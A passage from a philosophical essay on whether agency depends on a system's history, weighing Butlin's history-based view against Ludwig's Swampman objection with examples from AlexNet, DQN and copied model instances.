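| Trained network with fixed weights | Yes | Yes | Only within its input |
| Copy of that network | No | Yes, the original's | Only within its input |
| Swampman, on his first steps | No | No, it is a coincidence | Yes |
| Newborn foal, on its first steps | No | Mostly not, it comes from evolution | Yes |

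Butlin accepts that Swampman wouldn't be an agent at first. Ludwig thinks this sort of conclusion is a reason to reject the theory. He says that if somebody had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain what they do by citing their reasons. The point is even clearer if the person is you. If you learned that you had come into existence five minutes ago, you would still say that you opened the window because you wanted fresh air.

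Ludwig seems to be right about who opened the window. If a branch falls towards Swampman and he jumps out of the way, it is hard to believe that nobody jumped, or that we must investigate his origins before we can say who did. He notices the branch, and he would have stayed put if it had been falling elsewhere. Davidson's point about recognition is more convincing, because remembering a friend requires having met the friend. Dodging a branch doesn't obviously require any such history.

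Butlin's main reason for relying on history is that theories based only on what is happening in a system at the time have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN. Once trained, both turn an input into an output with little reasoning in between. This is a good reason to think that history helps to settle what a system's outputs are *for*. The number DQN attaches to moving left is an estimate of future points because of how training produced it, and someone who found the same number in a machine of unknown origin might not be able to tell what it estimated. But Swampman's case suggests that a system can still be the one that does something even when we can't tell from its past what it was trying to do.

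A copied network also starts to acquire its own past as soon as it is in use. Suppose two copies of the same model investigate two slow websites. One runs a test and finds that its site's database is working properly, while the other finds that its site's database is overloaded. From then on they do different things, although they have the same weights and training. The first copy goes on to look at the site's images, and to explain why, we have to mention the test that it ran itself.
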